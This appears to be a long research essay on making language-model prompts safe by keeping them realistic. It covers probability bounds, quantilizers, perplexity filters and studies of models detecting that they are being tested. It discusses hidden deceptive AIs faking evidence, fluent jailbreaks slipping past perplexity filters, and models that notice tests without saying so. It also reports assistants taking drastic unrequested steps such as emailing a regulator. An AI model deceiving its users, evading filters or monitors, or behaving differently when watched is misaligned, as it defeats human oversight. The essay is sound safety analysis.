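Three candidate rules show how much the choice of features matters. A role rule would allow a prompt if it puts the person in a job that real people hold. A reply rule would apply to one answer at a time, allowing it if people have often answered similar questions. A circumstances rule would allow a prompt only if real people have had about the same information, power and supervision. Under this rule, how the replies will actually be used would also count, even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

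**A doctor facing a new disease.** All three rules should allow this prompt, although the disease has no precedent. In early 2020, doctors around the world were treating COVID-19 with little idea of what would work, and they wrote about it at length. A model can learn from their accounts that doctors who don't know the answer isolate patients, treat symptoms and consult colleagues, but it can't learn which drug will cure the next disease. This makes the imitator less useful, but it is little reason to fear how the imitator will act. A rule that rejected every prompt containing something new would therefore exclude many harmless ones.

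The role rule and the reply rule both allow one "person" to answer ten million users at once, because each conversation looks like ordinary advice. Suppose human advisers give a disastrous answer once in a million conversations. Advisers who have 20 conversations a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years would each have 200,000 conversations, and about four in five would retire without giving a disastrous answer. An equally good imitator would give about ten such answers if it had one conversation with each of its ten million users.

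Ten million conversations are only 50 careers' worth, so the number alone has precedent. But 50 advisers have different blind spots, and when one makes a bad mistake, the others can hear about it before they repeat it. An imitator that always plays the same adviser may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a similar question, at the same time. Developers could reduce this risk by having the model play many different advisers. Mentioning the other users in the prompt would make things worse, because nobody has ever known that they were talking privately to ten million people, so there is no record of how such a person would behave.

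When a worker has to rely on notes instead of memory, the same work can have human precedent or lack it, depending on how the prompt explains the missing memory. Nurses starting a shift and temporary workers rely on notes that other people left, so a prompt about a new employee reading a predecessor's file has good precedent, as long as the file is of a size that a real predecessor might have left. If the prompt describes someone reading years of notes in their own handwriting and remembering none of them, the closest precedents are patients with severe memory loss. Few of those patients hold research jobs, and most people in that position would be alarmed.

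Suppose the model's text goes straight to the controls of a chemical plant. If the prompt describes an operator at a control panel, the model can imitate people who do that job. The role rule and the reply rule would also allow a prompt describing an engineer answering a colleague's email, but the engineer expects the colleague to check the suggestion before acting on it, and people take risks in email that they wouldn't take at the controls. Here, unlike in the case of the ten million users, a more truthful prompt gives the imitator better precedent. Even then, real operators have colleagues nearby and time to think, so a model issuing thousands of commands an hour would again lack human precedent.

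The circumstances rule handles all four cases best, but it is the hardest to apply. Someone reading only the prompt cannot tell that the engineer's email is connected to a valve.

### Choosing a date

A prompt's date can matter more than any of these features, because it determines which AI systems could exist when someone writes the text. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, an essay written under Hubinger's mentorship, identifies two separate sources of risk, the unlikelihood of the prompt's conditions and the length of the imagined period. The essay argues that a request for a thousand years of history under weak conditions would probably return the work of a misaligned AI, while a request for ten years might be fine.

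These two risks conflict when a user wants an extraordinary result, so Hubinger and colleagues declined to recommend setting prompts in either the present or the future. The future may contain powerful AIs with many different motives. But a request set in the present can only produce what could plausibly happen now, so it may leave some of the model's abilities unused. It also makes fiction a more likely explanation. The present can even be the stranger setting, because a full solution to the alignment problem is less likely to appear today than in ten years, so its appearance now would be stronger evidence of a hidden AI.

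The table uses invented figures to show how this works for a prompt containing evidence of a full solution. It assumes that a malign AI, if one exists, would certainly fake that evidence, and that the figures for people apply if none exists.

| Date in the prompt | Chance that people have a solution | Chance that a malign AI exists | Chance that an AI faked the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
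| One year ahead | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Ten years ahead | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 2050 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 67% |

With these figures, ten years from now is by far the safest date and today is the worst. The order changes for a routine trial review, because people are practically certain to write such reviews whatever the date. The risk is then at most the chance that a malign AI exists, which is lowest today. A user who expects powerful AI within a few years would enter much higher figures in the upper rows of the third column, and might then find no date acceptable for the extraordinary request.

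Hubinger and colleagues note that when a prompt is set in the future, a user can first check what probability the model gives to the events the prompt describes. They expect this to be much harder for a prompt set in an altered present. Developers could instead remove from the training data whatever makes the altered present implausible, but this fails if the model learns to predict the filtering.

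If a prompt is set in the future, the model may not forecast at all. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. However, nearly all of this training would involve very short time gaps, and leaving large gaps in the data would give the model only a few examples of longer ones. Success at predicting next week's articles may not carry over to predicting articles from 2050.

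Their tests with future-dated articles also suggest caution about using a model to judge what is realistic. The GPT-3.5-era model often rejected these articles as inauthentic, but it accepted one about snow in New York dated July and one about Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to a year without midterms. These mistakes are weak evidence about current models.

### Settings in the past

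Past settings avoid the problem of self-fulfilling predictions, which affects the other settings. If people trade on a model's forecast of a share price, a predicted fall can cause the sales that make the price fall. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might learn to favour such predictions, and so push events towards whatever is easiest to predict. It can't do this with a year that it knows is over.

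Instead of training a model only on old text, developers could train it on all the available data and prompt it with a past that never happened. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of describing a nuclear war in 2020 to a model whose data runs to 2022 and contains no such war. The model might accept this as an alternative history, treat the prompt as a novel, or infer that a deceptive AI had tampered with the past. Hubinger and colleagues think the approach would be very promising if models could handle such prompts properly, because a user could describe a history in which powerful AI is unlikely and let researchers in that history work for a long time. However, the model has evidence that it exists, so it might steer every alternative history towards its own creation, reintroducing the AI that the user meant to exclude.

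*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* proposes a more modest use of the past. Suppose researchers choose between two research plans for fairly random reasons, and later learn that their plan failed and the other would have worked. They could take a model whose data ends before the choice and ask it what would have happened if they had chosen the other plan. This is close to an ordinary situation, because real people nearly chose the other plan. The insight behind the prompt may still have been improbable at the time.

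In 2022, Adam Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors, decided to exclude altered pasts entirely. He had earlier imagined a world that strictly banned machine learning while researchers spent thousands of years on alignment. He then considered what would remain possible if models were bad at predicting worlds very unlike ours. For example, given a prompt that prevents the industrial revolution, a model might still produce a history with aeroplanes because they are common in its training data. That history would be improbable and artificially narrow, and its other contents would be hard to foresee. He therefore assumed that models can predict futures consistent with their training data but not different pasts, and allowed conditions only on events after the data ends.

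Restricting prompts to realistic contexts still leaves room for useful ones. Jermyn suggests asking for the contents of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, five years from now, or sooner if five years seems too risky. A user could make a small change to the world by adding to the prompt that researchers spend more time on the most important questions. The user could then ask what the researchers wish they had done in those five years, and use the answer to write the next prompt.

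For a user to have more than five years to ask questions safely, the prompt has to describe conditions that delay powerful AI. Jermyn's example is a United States ban on exporting the designs of machine-learning chips. The US designs most of these chips, and other countries manufacture them. He thought the condition was fairly mild because the US has a long history of protectionist policies and a government could easily call chips a matter of national security. The ban would delay chip production by a few years while companies built factories in the US, and it would extend the safe period by about as much.

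The chip ban has advantages over the nuclear war. Governments have often restricted trade, so it has many precedents, and an alignment researcher living under the ban would have a normal working day. But the ban would delay AI much less than the war would. The United States has since restricted exports of some advanced AI chips, so a model trained on recent data might assign a reasonable probability to a further ban, but that data would also include evidence of how much the earlier restrictions delayed AI.

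Jermyn thought a user might gain much more time by working in stages. Once a few years were safe, a prompt could describe the growth of a religion that finds dignity only in the products of human work, which would turn people away from AI. The order matters because the model might attribute large, coordinated changes in human values to an AI if a prompt began with them. He suggested exploring such histories gradually, perhaps a month at a time. Each step may have some precedent, but a researcher at the end would be living in a society unlike any on record.

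These conditions have to be given to the model as text. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests writing the documents that would exist in the desired world. For worldwide cooperation on alignment, these would be press statements, news stories and research papers, followed by a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030" for the model to continue. The essay also advises using the broadest sufficient condition, because each unnecessary detail makes the world less likely. This advice is hard to follow with invented documents, since a convincing news story about a chip ban has to include details such as a date, a minister and some reaction from the industry.

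### Whether a prompt can reach another world

Jermyn's conditions assume that a prompt can make a model predict a different future. John Wentworth doubted this for the futures that matter most. A commenter on his 2022 essay disagreed, pointing out that the training data contains plenty of fiction set in other worlds. The commenter also suggested asking for a post by a researcher who had spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly environment, without mentioning the year 2050.

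Wentworth replied that authors in our world wrote all of that fiction. The model would therefore produce what someone today imagines a researcher in a safer world would write. But people today don't know what that researcher would have discovered, which is why we would ask the model.

The commenter then said that a model given a prompt such as "a post from a researcher in 2050" could treat the post as a story and follow the conventions of fiction, or treat it as real and extrapolate from current trends. The commenter believed that enough prompting would get the model close to the second reading.

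Wentworth accepted that a model could extrapolate to future dates. Posts in the training data come from many different years, so it could learn how they change over time and continue the trend to 2050. He did not accept that it could extrapolate to a world safe from AI takeover, because all the data comes from one world. If that world is heading for a takeover, nothing in the data shows how people write in a world that isn't. He allowed one exception, a text containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe environment, but nobody could write that text without already knowing how to simulate them.

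Hubinger and colleagues take a view closer to the commenter's. They say a prompt selects from all the worlds to which the model gives some probability, whether or not any training document came from one. They also doubt that a capable model could represent only an author, because what people write depends heavily on the world around them. Wentworth's calculation in bits assumes that a model gives humanity some chance of surviving. If so, worlds without a takeover have some probability despite the "zero variation" in the data, and a prompt can select them.

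The dispute is therefore mostly about odds. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a safer world in which a document like the prompt really appears, and a 1 in 100 chance to someone in our world making up the same document. The made-up version is then ten times as likely, so the user gets a present-day author's guess. The best way to change those odds would be to include details that only a researcher in the safer world could know, but those details are what the user hopes to learn. So even if Wentworth is wrong in principle, he is probably right about many of the prompts people would most want to use.

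For prompt A the dispute hardly matters, because the imagined statistician lives in the same world as the statisticians who really write reviews. The commenter's researcher has partial human precedent. Many people have worked for 30 years in stable, research-friendly places, and a model could learn from their papers in the training data how a long, undisturbed career tends to develop. But none of them spent those 30 years on the alignment of today's AI systems, so the model would have to work out the findings itself.

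## What a prompt's probability can guarantee

A reviewer can defend prompt A by pointing to the thousands of statisticians who have written similar reviews. Most of the other prompts have less precedent, and judging them depends on which features the reviewer thinks matter. Probability provides a limit that requires less judgment. If a condition is fairly probable, imposing it can raise the risk of a bad outcome by only a limited amount, whatever the cause of the outcome.

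### The bound

Let B be a bad outcome, such as the model writing a manipulative document, and let C be the condition a user imposes. P(B) is the probability of the bad outcome with no condition, and P(B | C) is its probability given the condition. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(B | C) = P(B and C) / P(C).

B and C cannot happen together more often than B happens at all, so

P(B | C) ≤ P(B) / P(C).

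If P(B) is 1 in a billion and P(C) is 1 in 1,000, the risk under the condition is at most 1 in a million. Out of a trillion samples from the model, about 1,000 would be bad and about a billion would meet the condition. Even if all 1,000 bad samples met the condition, they would make up only 1 in a million of that billion. Each bit of improbability in the condition, meaning each halving of P(C), doubles this upper bound.

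The user doesn't have to know what might go wrong, because the same limit covers parodies, hidden AIs and people whom power has corrupted. It also holds exactly for a real language model, even one that understands the world poorly. A language model gives a document a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so continuing an opening is the same as conditioning on documents that begin that way.

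### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same arithmetic in a 2016 workshop paper on a different problem. The problem was to find an alternative to AI systems that pick whichever action scores highest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

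A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action, for example how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the best fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes to always take the highest-scoring action in the distribution.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This is because a quantilizer samples only from the top fraction q of the base distribution, which makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up the results gives the bound. For example, if 1,000 actions are equally likely and one of them is a disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer picks from the 10 highest-scoring actions. If the disaster is among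 those 10, its probability rises from 0.1% to 10%, which is the full 100-fold increase the bound allows. Otherwise it falls to zero.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score. Any strategy that made some action more than 1/q times as likely would exceed the limit if all the cost came from that action.

Conditioning on "this action is in the top 1%" is the same as using a quantilizer with q = 0.01. A prompt selects texts by their opening, not their quality, but the same limit on risk applies, with the prompt's probability in place of q.

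### When the guarantee holds

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when Taylor's guarantee applies. The paper splits an action's true value into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part can only be negative, and it lowers the true value by k points on average when people do the task, then a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. For example, if k is 1 point and q is 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 10 points on average.

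The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be hugely positive. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unseen benefit of a million points and the other half an unseen harm of a million. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer that favours the harmful half loses a million points each time. Carey proved that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a less technical essay on the same results, argues that this is the realistic case for a fully general, autonomous system, because its actions could bring enormous benefits or harms. It allows that quantilizers might suit narrower tasks, where doing slightly better than a person is enough and the score or the demonstrations capture everything important.

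The bound on prompts avoids this difficulty because a bad outcome's probability can't be negative and nothing can cancel it. But the bound only limits how often disasters happen. It doesn't guarantee that the results are good on balance.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks in which the score rewarded the wrong thing. In one, a car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, so a system trained to maximise the score stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. Quantilizers did better than score-maximisers on the true goal in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one, a hopping robot, when they copied the best 1% of demonstrations. The theory covered only one of the tasks, a pinball game, where quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These results, from three small tasks and approximate quantilizers,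 support choosing a quantilizer over a maximiser but give little reason to prefer it to an imitator.

### Why the bound fails for ordinary prompts

If each token carries 3 bits of improbability, a 200-token prompt, only a few paragraphs long, has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. Dividing a risk of 1 in a billion by that probability gives an upper bound of about 10¹⁷¹, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. At this rate, the bound reaches 1 after about ten tokens, roughly a short sentence.

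Carey raised this objection in an online comment about treating language models as quantilizers. He wrote that they can be seen that way, but that their q is the chance that a person would write the exact prompt, which is so low that the guarantee is very weak.

The failure doesn't mean that long prompts are dangerous. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every bad outcome comes with this exact prompt, and for a routine trial review that is absurd. The exact formula is

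P(B | C) = P(B) × P(C | B) / P(C),

where P(C | B) is the probability of the condition given the bad outcome. The bound replaces P(C | B) with 1. A useful guarantee for long prompts therefore needs either a more probable condition or a better estimate of P(C | B).

### The probability of an event

A user who imagines a ban on exporting chip designs cares about the ban, not the wording of the news story. Suppose 1 in 100 of the front pages the model would write for next year report such a ban. If the condition is "a front page reporting a ban", the bound is useful again, because a 1 in a billion risk rises to at most 1 in 10 million.

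That figure is an average over all the front pages the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. Individual pages can be far riskier. The average only ensures that pages with a risk above 1 in 10,000 have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The guarantee therefore applies to a page sampled from the model's predictions, but not to one the user writes by hand, which might be one of the high-risk pages.

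To get a random page, the user could have the model write front pages until one reports a ban, which would take about 100 attempts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar method for avoiding evidence that contradicts itself. For example, a second AI would judge whether an image contains a dog, and the user would condition on that verdict rather than on a particular image. They warn that if a second AI makes the evidence, the predictor may recognise that AI's work and start predicting what it would produce. A model prompted with its own front pages could have the same problem.

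Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* suggests another way to broaden a condition, by listing many alternatives joined by "or". This keeps the event probable, but a bare list is an odd document, and the model may recognise it as a made-up prompt.

### Average bits per token

Another repair is to limit the average improbability of a prompt's tokens, which treats long and short prompts alike. This would catch gibberish but miss improbable events described in ordinary prose. Suppose a 200-token news story is normal except for a few words announcing something that had a 1 in a million chance of happening. Those words add about 20 bits, which raises the average from 3 bits a token to 3.1. A few unusual surnames could raise the average as much.

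An average also gives no guarantee about the whole text. Taylor made a similar point with an imaginary program that buys or sells one share every minute, where both actions are equally normal. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the result as software. The full sequence could be the code of a hostile AI even though each trade is normal.

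Even over short sequences, repeated selection can make a disastrous outcome much more likely. A system that makes two separate decisions, each from the top eighth of the options, can make a disastrous pair of actions 64 times as likely as it was before selection, whereas choosing once from the top eighth of all possible pairs makes it at most 8 times as likely. Similarly, a program that picks each of 200 tokens from the better half of the options could make a particular text 2²⁰⁰ times as likely.

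### Comparing authors

The most promising repair compares how well different authors would account for the prompt. The model's odds that a prompt x has a non-human author are

odds before reading × P(x | non-human author) / P(x | human author).

The last two terms form the likelihood ratio. A text's length affects both, so most of the 600 bits cancel. If a trial review would have 600 bits of improbability if a statistician wrote it and 599 if an AI did, reading it only doubles the odds that an AI wrote it.

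If each token is a twentieth of a bit more probable coming from an AI, nobody would notice the difference in any one word, but over 200 tokens it adds up to 10 bits and multiplies the odds that an AI wrote the text by about 1,000. The test can therefore detect patterns that a human reader would miss, but an equally small error in each token's estimate would distort the result just as much.

The numerator is hard to estimate. Developers have plenty of text from present-day chatbots and could use it to estimate how likely a chatbot is to write the prompt. But a malign AI trying to pass as a person would avoid a chatbot's habits, so its true probability of writing a humanlike prompt would be higher than that estimate. The test would then give false reassurance about the most dangerous author.

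Jermyn's example of a month of specified weather, given in reply to Wentworth, shows why the ratio is a better guide than the total. The month has about 30 bits of improbability, but it would be just as improbable if there were a hidden AI with no interest in the weather. The ratio is therefore 1, and the month is no evidence of an AI. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, another of Jermyn's 2022 essays, makes the same distinction, describing the danger as asking for worlds that are unlikely in ways that make a deceptive AI more likely. A rule against every improbable prompt would reject the harmless month along with the sudden solution to the alignment problem.

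### If an AI could arrange the weather

This reassurance depends on the AI having no reason or no way to bring about that particular month. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that a manipulative AI can foresee any condition and fake it perfectly, as in the earlier odds calculation. Under that assumption, the specified month is as suspicious as any other evidence with a 1 in a billion chance, and P(C | B) is close to 1, the bound's worst case.

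Jermyn, commenting on the essay, questioned how much this assumption matters. An AI that had to guess the condition would often guess wrong. If users drew up ten equally good conditions and picked one at random, its chance of guessing correctly would be at most 1 in 10. He thought there might be 1,000 weather patterns that would push politics in a helpful direction.

James Lucassen, who co-wrote the essay, replied with a calculation. Suppose a helpful condition has a 1 in 4 chance of happening naturally. Conditioning on it multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by 4. Now suppose there are four such conditions, no two of which can happen together, and the user picks one at random. The AI guesses the user's pick 1 time in 4, which matches the natural probability, so the odds don't change. But the four conditions cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened anyway and the user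 has gained nothing.

If the four conditions each have a 1 in 8 chance, the odds double, because the AI still guesses right 1 time in 4. Conditioning on "one of these four happens", which has a 1 in 2 chance, also doubles the odds. In both cases, picking a condition at random does no better than using a weaker condition. Jermyn accepted the point, but Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random choice.

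The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 weather patterns. If each has a 1 in a billion chance and the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the right one, the odds of a hidden AI still rise by a factor of about a million. A user could bring the ratio back to 1 by tossing a coin for each day's weather, since no AI could guess the result. But weather chosen by coin tosses would almost never get the right politicians elected. The hidden AI only has to guess among the patterns that are useful to the user, which are the ones a user will ask for.

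*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* also advises never conditioning on an event less probable than the odds the model gives to a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that some other plan succeeds. Suppose the odds of such an AI are 1 in a million. If the other plan has a 90% chance of success, its odds are 9 to 1, and the lower limit is 9 in a million. At that limit, the model gives a 90% chance that the answer is free of manipulation, so a prompt that would otherwise be certain to work only matches the other plan. If the other plan has a 10% chance, the limit falls to about 1 in 9 million. The essay warns against going anywhere near the limit, because the user would need extraordinary confidence in the forecasts behind it.

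A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* proposed a stricter rule of simulating only worlds that are decently probable given today's world. The commenter reasoned that we assume our world contains no hidden AI, but a future very unlikely to follow from it gets more of its probability from other pasts that fit the prompt, many of which could be dangerous. Jermyn asked why a scheming AI should be a likelier cause of a strange event than people doing something strange. For most strange events, the answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the event is with a hidden AI than without one. A rule based on total probability will therefore be stricter than necessary in some cases, but it doesn't require estimating how a hidden AI would behave.

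### Sampling many answers

Some users might leave the prompt alone, draw 1/q answers and keep the best, which is the usual way to turn a model into a quantilizer. With 1,000 draws, any particular answer is at most 1,000 times as likely to come out as with one draw, so Taylor's limit still applies.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Jermyn concluded that picking the best of many answers gains little. Keeping the best of 1,000 adds about 10 bits of selection, but it takes 1,000 times as much computing and can multiply the risk by 1,000. He thought the computing would be better used on a larger model or longer training. The selection that makes the answer more capable can also make it more dangerous, because the best answer might come from a capable biologist having the best day of their life or from a deceptive AI posing as that biologist.

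One reader replied that Jermyn should have compared a quantilizer with a system that optimises without a generative model, not with the generative model the quantilizer draws from. A quantilizer is meant to be safer than such a system when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. This is a good reply, and Carey's small experiments are consistent with it. But it implies that most of Jermyn's point holds for prompts, because someone who already has an imitator gets the safest results by using it unfiltered. The reader added that developers could reduce the computation needed by training a second model on the selected answers.

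Another reader suggested asking only for work that is good by present standards, then training the model on its own answers so that its standard for good work rose in small steps. Jermyn still worried that a continuous path might lead from an average person to a very dangerous model. The bound supports his worry, since ten rounds of keeping the better half of the answers can multiply the risk by about 1,000, the same as one round of keeping the best thousandth.

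A prompt can select much more strongly than sampling, using almost no compute. A 20-token description of a brilliant author may carry 60 bits, and matching that by sampling would take about a billion billion draws. Many of those bits only determine the description's wording, so not all of them select for a better author. Still, a user who types a flattering description may not notice how strongly they are selecting, as they would if they had to generate every draw.

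### Whose probabilities

The bound, like the hidden-AI calculation, uses the model's probabilities, not the user's. If a user assigns an event a probability of 1 in 100 and the model assigns it 1 in 10 million, the bound on the risk is 100,000 times higher than the user believes.

P(B) is even harder to establish, because it depends on whether the base distribution deserves trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains quantilizers with a heap of apples that contains one rotten one. Someone who picks an apple at random will probably get a good one without inspecting any. But the essay raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and how anyone would estimate their errors or choose an acceptable risk. It warns that performance seems to improve as the user adjusts a quantilizer's setting, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

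Text by real people is the obvious base distribution, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting for a good person who describes how they would do the task. The essay notes that the model may then imitate someone who only believes they are good. A model trained on the whole web also doesn't start from a purely human distribution, because the web now includes AI text.

Testing can show only that P(B) is moderately low. If developers read a million samples and find nothing bad, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. For a condition with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the bound then allows a risk of up to 3 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to the 1 in a million from the first example would take about 3 billion clean samples and reviewers who could recognise a manipulative document.

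## Checking whether a prompt is realistic in practice

A developer who wants to allow only realistic prompts needs a way to reject the others, preferably before the model generates any output. The method that takes the least computation is to reject any prompt to which the model assigns too low a probability, since the model computes these probabilities anyway.

### Perplexity filters

These filters usually measure perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average bits per token. Text that averages 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, so predicting each token is about as hard as guessing among eight equally likely ones.

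This method can fail because generative models sometimes give unfamiliar data a higher probability than their training data, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues describe in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) gives the example of image models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, which gave pictures of house numbers a higher probability than those photographs. This happens most readily when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the training data.

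This can happen with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. Yet real runs usually contain about ten tails, and a run with none turns up about once in 38,000 tries. A filter that rejects only improbable sequences would accept the run of 100 heads. Nalisnick's group proposed testing for typicality instead, which means rejecting new data if its probability is too far above or below the usual value for real data. The test caught the unfamiliar data in several of the cases where a simple threshold had failed.

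Engineers built perplexity filters for language models to stop an attack in which a program searches for a near-gibberish string that makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), the filter caught every such string, but it also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. When the search also favoured low perplexity, 32% of the ten-token strings got past a version of the filter that examined ten tokens at a time.

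Later work has found more of both kinds of error. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every subject. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, multilingual text and jargon to that list. Perplexity filters also miss attacks written in fluent prose. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a filter flagged none of 3,000 such records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful attacks. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026), a filter set to flag 1% of real prompts missed a third of the fluent attacks. The fabricated passages in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) had lower perplexity than genuine financial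 text.

Users who want a journal article from 2050 will write fluently even without trying to evade a filter, so prompt C would probably pass. Prompt A, with its drug names and statistical notation, is more likely to fail.

### Asking a model whether a prompt is real

A second model could judge whether the prompt is a genuine document. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this judge would have to be at least as good at spotting fakes as the imitator. Otherwise the imitator might notice a clue that the judge missed and treat the prompt as made up.

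Hubinger and colleagues doubt the method because some facts are easier to check than to fake, as in the example of the unfactored number. A prompt writer can leave such facts out and let the model consider the possibilities, but it is hard to be sure that none remain. Everyday documents have a milder version of the problem. An invented review of a clinical trial needs a registry number, dates and hospitals that agree with one another and with everything the model has read, and one mismatch is enough to show that it is fake. Hubinger and colleagues allow that faking may be easier than checking for some kinds of problem, and they would not be worried if a model were better at writing realistic text than at detecting fakes.

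Safety testers have now measured this balance because they have a similar problem. They want to know how a chatbot behaves in real use, but it may behave differently if it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript and scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family, the newest model did best.

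Those AUROCs are well above chance but too low for a good filter. Suppose the scores for real and staged transcripts form two bell curves of equal width. To catch 90% of staged transcripts, a filter would also have to reject about a third of the real ones at an AUROC of 0.89, and about 60% at 0.76.

A model's verdict also depends on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 transcripts from two sets of test tasks that resemble real work, one of them in software engineering. It almost never said "test" when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but nearly always did when asked where the same transcripts came from. Real coding sessions were also hard to classify, with six models rating them about 0.5 on average on a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (test). A developer could have a person review such doubtful cases.

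Direct comparison is easier for a model than judging one transcript at a time. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied tests in which an "auditor" model plays the user and supplies the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. They showed the tested model a staged transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the staged one half the time. The actual rates were 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

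To improve these figures, the auditor drafted four versions of each message, revised each one twice after criticism from a copy of the tested model, and kept the version that the copy found most like real use. The win rates rose to 23%, 26%, 7% and 6%. The tests also drifted from their purpose, because realistic conversations seldom lead to the situation the tester wants to examine. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticism took the purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In a separate set of coding tests, running the tested model inside software that programmers use raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

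Part of the gap probably comes from the subject matter. Alignment tests contain temptations and ethical traps, which are rare in the ordinary chats that Ahlqvist and colleagues used for comparison, so an invented trial review might do better. The researcher Igor Ivanov wrote in an online comment that his alignment tests had become indistinguishable from production data. If so, the gap can close for some scenarios, though nobody has shown this for prompts to an imitator.

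### What the model's own verdict is worth

The imitator is the easiest judge to arrange. It is also the best informed about whether a prompt looks made up, which matters mainly because it affects how the imitator continues the prompt. The measurements suggest that the imitator, if it reported its judgment accurately, would reject most invented prompts, including many that a realistic-context rule is supposed to allow.

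A model may recognize that a prompt is a test without saying so. GPT-5.5 hardly ever mentioned being tested, yet it picked out the staged transcript 99% of the time when Ahlqvist and colleagues asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear rule can separate test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity. The rule worked on models that had only been pre-trained, which are the most similar to a pure imitator, and it worked better after fine-tuning. But in more than 93% of the samples from each of six models, the text showed no sign that the model had noticed. A developer with access to the model's internals could therefore check for this signal instead of relying on the model to report it.

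Whether a prompt looks real also affects behaviour, at least in finished assistants. OpenAI researchers wrote in 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced alignment test results. When Ahlqvist's group made their tests more realistic, GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, while Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. The realistic tests also presented different situations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking real.

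Even a perfect realism judge would miss the worst case, a document that a malign AI has published to deceive its readers, because that document is genuine in the sense the judge checks for. For example, a prompt might contain a complete solution to the alignment problem, with consistent news coverage, plausible signatures and the right dates. Better details would make the judge more confident in passing the prompt, but they wouldn't make it more likely that people had found a solution. A realism check mostly protects against the imitator treating the prompt as made up, which Hubinger's group rated as a minor problem.

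### Date and source tags

Developers could label every training document with its date and web address instead of judging finished prompts. Hubinger's group describe a version in which the tags appear at random points in the text, with the date and address in random order. Because a tag can come anywhere, a user can end an untagged prompt with the marker that opens a tag and read the model's prediction of the date and address. If the model predicts "2023" and a humour site after the opening of prompt C, the user knows that the model is treating the prompt as a 2023 page from a humour site.

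Explicit dates do work on a smaller scale. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites research from 2022 in which adding dates to training text made it possible to ask a model for facts as of a given year. But no real documents from 2050 exist yet, so asking for that year still depends on the model generalising beyond the dates in its training data.

The evidence a tag gives a model is limited by how often such tags are false. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 carries a false tag naming a respected research site. The tag then multiplies the odds that a text really comes from that site by at most about 1,000, or 10 bits. That is enough for a routine post, but if a text is a million times as likely to be a parody as a genuine post, the odds with the tag are still 1,000 to 1 in favour of parody.

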